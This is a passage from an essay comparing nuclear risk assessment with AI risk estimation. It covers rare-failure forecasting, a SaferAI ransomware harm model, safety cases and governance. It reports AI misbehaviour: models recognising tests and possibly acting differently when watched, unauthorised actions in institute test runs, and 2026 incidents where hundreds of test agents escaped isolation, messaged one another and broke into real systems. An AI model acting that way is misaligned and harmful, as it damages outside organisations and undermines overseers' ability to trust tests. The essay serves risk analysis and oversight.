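Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because they used small models and a very simple event, the appearance of one particular word-piece. They ran about 4 billion inputs to find the true rates, which lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and gave each method only about 65,000 inputs. Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is a stronger check than any reactor calculation has had. But the models had at most four layers, and the tester knew exactly how the inputs were generated, whereas no company knows exactly what inputs its future customers will send.

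In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, worked with full-sized models. They used the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random, so every prompt has some probability of producing a given dangerous answer, even if it does not do so when tested. A tester can calculate this probability for a specified answer by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word-piece. A test that produces no dangerous answers can therefore still show how likely each prompt was to produce a specified one.

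They then applied extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from the highest in each of the past 30 years. If p(n) is the highest probability found among n prompts, their method expects roughly

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants fitted to the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^12 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent from 12 to 6, and the formula continues the pattern.

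| Prompts | Highest chance of the dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10^12 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | test |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | forecast |
| 100 million | 1 in 32 | forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, but the forecast is that a set of 100 million prompts would include one that produces the dangerous answer 3 percent of the time.

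Jones and colleagues reported that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. That range makes the method worth using, but forecasting from 10,000 prompts to a billion means extending the trend by a factor of 100,000, and nobody has checked that it holds that far. The future prompts must also be of the same kind as the tested ones. The fitted curve would give no warning of a rare phrase that abruptly changes the model's behaviour, just as the smaller waves on Japan's coast gave little warning of the 2011 tsunami.

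### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. They also noted that software lacks the continuity on which other engineers rely. A bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a nine-tonne one, but a program may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them.

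Language models make this worse, because people can type anything into them. Suppose that medical questions make up 1 percent of test prompts and 20 percent of real ones, and that the model gives dangerous answers to one medical question in 1,000 and to nothing else. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000 in the test and 1 in 5,000 in use. A developer who knows the real proportions can correct for this, but the proportions change as people find new uses for the model after its release. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part. They therefore have no blueprint for predicting how it will behave in a new setting.

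Companies also replace their models within months. A billion clean uses of one model are good evidence about that model, but by the rule for repaired software, the count would restart when its successor arrives. If the successor is only slightly different, the old record should surely still count for something. How much depends on how similar the two models are, and developers have no agreed measure of that either. AI developers collect evidence much faster than reactor operators do, but they can use it for much less time, because power stations keep the same reactor for 40 years.

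Some users try to make the model fail. Unlike the weather at a reactor, they can search for weak points, trying thousands of wordings and keeping the one that works. He et al. separate conditions that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that respond to it, and suggest assuming the reasonable worst case for the second kind. A failure rate measured on random prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use. If a model fails on one random prompt in a million, a billion uses produce about 1,000 failures. If an attacker finds a wording that always works and posts it online, and one use in 10,000 copies it, those uses produce another 100,000 failures.

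A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A reactor pump cannot do this, but a reactor crew can if it knows an inspector is coming. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as the more likely test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This shows that models can often recognise a test, but not that they change their behaviour when they do.

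If models did behave differently when they recognised a test, a clean result would be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of test prompts and never fails on those, but otherwise fails once in 10,000 uses. In a test of 10,000 prompts, only 2,000 could then reveal a failure. The chance that they are all clean is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, instead of the 37 percent that the developer would calculate. The developer could make up for this with more prompts as long as the model failed to recognise a fixed share of them. If it recognised every one, no number would be enough, and the developer would have to make the tests more realistic or monitor the model in actual use.

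### Failures common enough to count

Some AI failures are common enough to measure directly in tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent range from about 4 to 15 percent. The upper end is less than four times the lower, compared with 14 times for the reactor accident rate, which is estimated from three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years.

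The range accounts only for chance variation between runs. It applies to the institute's staged runs, with their particular tasks, permissions and safeguards, and a company that gave the same system other work might see a much higher or lower rate. It also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 122 runs repeated a few tasks many times, one task could account for most of the ten cases, and the true uncertainty would be greater.

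Even so, a rate this high is easy to learn from. At 4 percent, the bottom of the range, someone who started 20 such runs would have a better than even chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. Developers can also test whether a remedy works. Distinguishing a rate of 8 percent from one of 4 percent takes about 550 runs before the change and 550 after it, which requires only computer time, while the same comparison for core melts would take longer than reactors have existed. As remedies succeed, the remaining risk becomes harder to measure. If the next 122 runs were all clean, they would show only that the rate was probably below 2.5 percent, or 25,000 per million runs.

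## 2023–2026: AI risk models, release as an experiment, and who sets the terms

Tests can show how often an AI system misbehaves, but the harm also depends on what happens next. If a model can write malicious code, the damage depends on how many criminals use it, which companies they attack and how well those companies defend themselves. Researchers have begun to estimate such harm by splitting the path to it into steps, much as Rasmussen's team did for core melts.

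### Two ways to adapt the reactor method

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the properties of the AI system. Assessors examine its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these properties to possible harms and backward from harms to the properties that would allow them. They follow a workbook that requires them to write down their assumptions.

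The framework uses broad bands of probability instead of single figures, and suggests the formula

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous event, so the three can be multiplied without assuming that the events are independent. If the capability has a 50 percent chance of existing, misuse then has a 1 percent chance, and harm after misuse has a 10 percent chance, the combined probability is 1 in 2,000.

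Searching property by property is a sensible response to the completeness problem because it may find combinations that nobody would have thought of as an accident, but it also produces a great many of them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming. They prefer to study a few scenarios in detail. For each, they first estimate the harm without AI, then ask experts how much an AI model of a given ability would add.

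SaferAI tried this on nine kinds of cyberattack. It published the steps of one calculation, so readers can trace each number to its source.

### A ransomware gang and its victims

The example comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). A gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-connected software. It copies each company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private.

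The attack has to succeed at nine uncertain steps. (Two preparatory steps count as certain.)

| Step | Best estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to them | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
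| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 6.4 percent. With 10 such gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the expected harm without AI is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Nobody has counted how often attackers succeed at each step, so SaferAI's analysts estimated the probabilities from related facts. One survey found that only 34 percent of medium-sized companies require a second proof of identity to log in, which suggested that attackers can often get administrator access. Another source reported that 58 percent of backups fail during recovery, which suggested that encrypting a victim's data usually does harm. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the whole model.

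Such surveys cover companies in general, but the estimate for each step after the first should cover only companies whose defences failed at the previous one. Suppose half of all companies are weak and fail to stop attackers 90 percent of the time at each of two steps, while the other half are strong and fail 10 percent of the time. The average failure rate is 50 percent at each step. But attackers who get past the first step are mostly inside weak companies, so they pass the second 82 percent of the time. Multiplying the survey averages gives a 25 percent chance of passing both steps, when the correct figure is 41 percent. Weak management is a common cause of failure at both steps, as contaminated fuel was for the diesel generators.

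### Where the other numbers came from

To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations, and that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40 percent of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent of that smaller group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs still left get in through software flaws. That makes about 9 gangs, which they rounded to 10. Their sources disagreed widely about the share that both steal and encrypt data, and two of them reported data theft in more than 90 percent of ransomware attacks. Using 90 percent instead of 40 would have more than doubled the number of gangs and the total harm.

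They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. The gang's working hours would allow about 150. Police and industry records suggested three or four successes per gang member each year, so a gang of ten would make about 350 attempts if 10 percent succeed. And if a gang needs one paid ransom a month, and 30 percent of victims pay, it has to make 12/(0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts. They settled on 200, giving most weight to working hours.

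The second and third estimates use a success rate of 10 percent, although the model produced 6.4 percent. Using 6.4 percent instead gives about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the 500 the analysts set as the top of their range. Either gangs make more attempts than the analysts assumed, or more than 6.4 percent of attacks succeed, or the records overstate the number of successes.

The damage figure has firmer support. In an industry survey, the average recovery cost for companies of this size was about $650,000. The analysts added $165,000 for ransom, calculated from a mean payment of $550,000 by 30 percent of victims. They derived that mean by applying a ratio from the previous year's survey.

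SaferAI gives a range for every input but calculated the $102 million by simple multiplication. If the errors are independent and each range is roughly log-normal, as Rasmussen's team assumed for failure rates, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 13 either way, which gives a range of $8 million to $1.3 billion. The number of gangs, which ranges from 1 to 40, contributes the most to this uncertainty. If it were known exactly, the factor would fall to about 6.

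The analysts also compared the result with an outside figure. The model implies about $210,000 in ransom per gang member each year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned that, they would collect about $600 million, close to one estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. This is a useful check on what a gang earns, but it does not test the most uncertain input, the number of gangs in the scenario, because that number cancels out of the calculation.

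### Adding AI to the estimate

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate what AI would change, and nine accepted. For each estimate, SaferAI named the hardest test problem that an AI model could solve and asked how likely a gang using that model would be to succeed at a given step of an attack. The problems came from two existing sets, one of hacking puzzles and one of flaws in real software. Each expert gave estimates at five levels of difficulty, discussed them with the group, and then revised them alone.

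The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many new gangs would form, and disagreed more as the problems got harder. They had little evidence to use, because there are no records linking success at solving a puzzle to success at robbing a company. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with an AI model prompted to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's. Because one model played all five specialists, their answers also share its errors and are closer to one opinion than to five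 independent ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculation showed more harm with the AI models of 2025 than without AI. In the other two, harm fell. The AI estimator thought that the tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, but Murray and colleagues also found a fault in the procedure. The model often gave narrower and more even ranges than the original ones, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Their formula for the mean of a quantity is

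(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6

With limits of 1 and 40 gangs and a best guess of 10, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the guess of 10 but narrows the limits to 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. Harm appears to drop by about a quarter, even though the estimator has not predicted any change.

SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions and calls them a starting point for criticism. It hopes the comparisons are more useful than the totals. The NRC took a similar position when it withdrew its support for the total in the Reactor Safety Study. But some of SaferAI's comparisons come from an estimator whose errors differ between scenarios, so those errors do not cancel when the scenarios are compared.

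### An attacker who can change route

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts tried to identify what such methods still lack. They take the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration but think its approach fits AI poorly, because analysts can specify a reactor's failures in advance, while an AI system works in open-ended surroundings. This overstates what reactor analysts could specify, since they left cable fires out of their main calculation. But the two cases do differ, because a reactor does one job with a fixed set of machines, while people keep finding new jobs for a general-purpose AI model.

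Analysts can use the same method for AI as for reactors, both to combine probabilities and to find weak points, but they mostly lack comparable data. Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates for pumps from coal plants, whereas nobody has equivalent rates for the parts of an AI model, because developers do not assemble it from separate parts with known functions. In the ransomware case, the analysts had statistics about gangs and victims but had to ask for opinions about what the AI would add.

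Misuse brings a further difficulty because attackers can respond to defences, whereas improving one diesel generator at a reactor does not make the other fail more often. Suppose a gang has a 6 percent chance of breaking in through a software flaw and a 5 percent chance with a stolen password, so it chooses the flaw. If companies then fix half of these flaws, a calculation that follows only that route gives a risk of 3 percent. But the gang can switch to passwords, so the risk falls only to 5 percent.

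SaferAI's method can represent a choice between routes if somebody has listed them. Networks of the kind it uses usually include a small extra probability, called a leak term, for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues say they set it to zero for simplicity. If two listed routes each have a 5 percent chance of success and an attacker can try both, the total is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8 percent. An unlisted third route as good as the others would raise it to 14.3 percent. The correct leak term is almost certainly above zero, but any value chosen would be a guess about routes the analyst has not thought of.

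The calculation also leaves out improvements in defence. Murray and colleagues expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but companies can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws. This omission makes the estimate too high and the missing routes make it too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Release as a test of the forecast

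Developers can find out some of this only by releasing a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that the best way to handle deployment was to learn quickly from use and adjust in small steps. This makes release an experiment in Krohn and Weyer's sense, and one acknowledged more openly than most reactors were. Altman's approach also resembles van de Poel's condition that people should expand a technology gradually.

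An experiment needs a hypothesis that it could refute, and Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical risk model supplies one. If the model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and recorded damage stays level, somebody has to review the model. A forecast that harm will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any result.

The test works only for large effects. In the surveys that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose by about half between 2023 and 2024 and then fell by nearly half in 2025. A tenfold increase would stand out against swings of that size, but a 30 percent increase would not, even though it would add up to a great deal of money worldwide. There is also no comparison group, because attackers and defenders everywhere can use a model once it is on sale. Police operations and ransom prices change in the same months, and their effects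 are hard to separate from the model's.

A small trial would supply a comparison, and it suits faults that appear in ordinary work, but it reveals much less about misuse. If a developer first gives a model to 10,000 vetted customers, their experience will show how often it gives bad advice or deletes the wrong file, but very little about what a ransomware gang would do with it, because the vetting is meant to keep gangs out. The developer has to rely on tests and risk models to estimate misuse until general release, when gangs can get access too.

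Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's own computers is easier than closing a power station. Once developers publish a model's files, however, they cannot withdraw it, because anyone may have kept a copy, and anyone with a copy may remove its safeguards. Developers who want to learn by releasing a model in steps would therefore do better to publish its files last.

### When test agents reached outside systems

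In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into real systems during their developers' tests. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

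These events look like precursors, because a barrier that the developers relied on failed and nothing worse followed. They also showed that the isolation of a test environment can fail and that agents counted as separate may act together. Multiplying the probabilities of 1,200 escapes as if they were independent would have been the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of diesel generators in a single basement.

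Turning the events into a rate is much harder. The NRC's analysts know what they are measuring the distance to, which is core damage, and they have event trees for the remaining steps. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent end point for AI agents, let alone drawn the tree. Suppose analysts did settle on one, that laboratories had run 10 million comparable tests, and that each of the four breaches had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to a disaster of that kind. The rate would be

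(4 × 0.001)/10,000,000 = 4 × 10^-10 per test

An analyst who thought the chance was 1 in 10 would get a rate a hundred times higher from the same record. The 10 million is also invented, because developers do not publish how many tests they run.

Analysts would also have to decide what counts as one event. An attack by seven hundred agents counts once when estimating how often attacks happen, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima counted once when estimating the time until the next accident. Analysts would need separate rates for ordinary work and for hacking tests, in which developers ask agents to break into systems.

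American reactor owners have to report faults, and the NRC publishes its analysis every year. In these cases a victim and two developers came forward, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar events went unnoticed or undisclosed. Anthropic's incidents began more than three months before the company announced them. A precursor programme for AI would need a duty to report in a common format and a count of the runs in which nothing happened. It would also need someone other than the developer to judge how close each event came to serious harm.

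### Who decides what to count

Every AI risk model contains the kind of choices that Wynne called framing. For example, SaferAI acknowledges in its report that attacks on critical services can kill people, but it measures all harm in dollars so that it can compare scenarios. An attack that closes a small hospital for a week might therefore rank below one that closes a large retailer.

SaferAI also chose its nine scenarios partly because it expected AI to make a difference in them. This was a reasonable use of scarce experts' time, but it means the finding that AI increases harm in seven of the nine is weaker evidence about cyberattacks in general than it may seem to someone who reads only the result.

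Someone then has to set a limit. Suppose a regulator allows expected losses of up to $200 million a year from attacks like the one above. The best estimate of $102 million is below the limit. But if that figure is a median with an error factor of 13, the mean is about $340 million, which is above the limit, and the upper end of the range is $1.3 billion. Whoever chooses which figure to compare with the limit therefore decides whether the same expert estimates pass or fail.

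At present AI companies make most of these choices. Their safety frameworks typically set a threshold for what a model can do, measured by tests, and promise certain precautions once a model reaches it. Murray and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not estimate harm, so nobody can say how much the precautions reduce it or whether they are enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model such risks by "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not specify these methods, and experts do not agree on them. Developers can therefore choose the method they use to estimate the risks of their own models.

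Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object to this arrangement in *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. They point out that early nuclear risk analyses helped establish how much risk society would accept from dangerous technology, and that later safety-critical and military systems had to meet such standards. No public body has decided how much risk is acceptable from AI. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own standards, shaped by talk of an arms race and by speculative dangers, and this makes it easier to put unreliable systems into military use.

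They are right that setting a limit on risk is a political decision, and that technical staff cannot derive the limit from a test. But nuclear regulators set a worse example than they suggest. The AEC's staff set their first numerical goals informally, and the agency kept its update of WASH-740 from the public while Congress was renewing the insurance law. Reactor regulators did have one relevant power, which was to refuse a licence. Companies that disagreed with their standards still had to meet them, though the public had little part in writing those standards.

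Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance through democratic debate. This division of work would answer part of the AI Now objection, although the developer would still choose the scenarios unless the auditors could add their own.

### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Some AI developers have begun to use safety cases to argue that a model is safe to release, much as Nuclear Electric did for its software at Sizewell B. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because its author does not set out to map every route to harm. A developer can, however, use a risk model in a safety case as evidence that it has considered the main dangers.

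A safety case that rests on many claims also needs very strong support for each one. If it rests on 20 claims and its author is 99 percent sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 82 percent if they are independent. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from 80 percent to 99 percent, with the highest figure applying when the claims are either all true or all false. To be 99 percent sure that 20 independent claims are all true, the author would have to be 99.95 percent sure of each. Few claims about how an AI model will behave in new surroundings can be made with that much confidence.

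In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed his own company to it. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". An auditor under such terms can find errors, but the company may be free to decide what to do about them.

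### Numbers that outsiders can check

These estimates are so rough that a developer might do better to admit that the risk is unknown, but it would still have to decide whether to release the model. Murray and colleagues accept that their figures are very uncertain, and publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. They think assessments in words alone do not allow this.

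Their own appendix supports this because it shows the working. A reader can find that two of the three estimates of attempts assume a success rate the model later contradicts, and can calculate what follows. A statement that the risk is moderate could not be checked this way. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues also describe a small trial in which they secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones before sending the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. One expert is a very small sample, and a planted error may be easier to spot than an unintended one, but the trial shows that a reviewer can catch false probabilities.

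Review by the same few people also has limits. Wisakanto and several SaferAI researchers, including Murray, helped write the workshop report that compares methods and recommends further work on them. The field is small, as reactor risk assessment was in the 1970s, so their agreement that risk modelling is worth pursuing is weaker evidence than the number of authors suggests. Insurers, police officers and people who have run a company through a ransomware attack would make different errors from these researchers.

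They would also bring different data. An evaluator inside an AI company can test what a model can do, but the largest uncertainty in the ransomware estimate was the number of gangs, which no AI company knows. Police forces and insurers hold some of the records that would reduce this uncertainty, including records of failed attacks that victims seldom make public.
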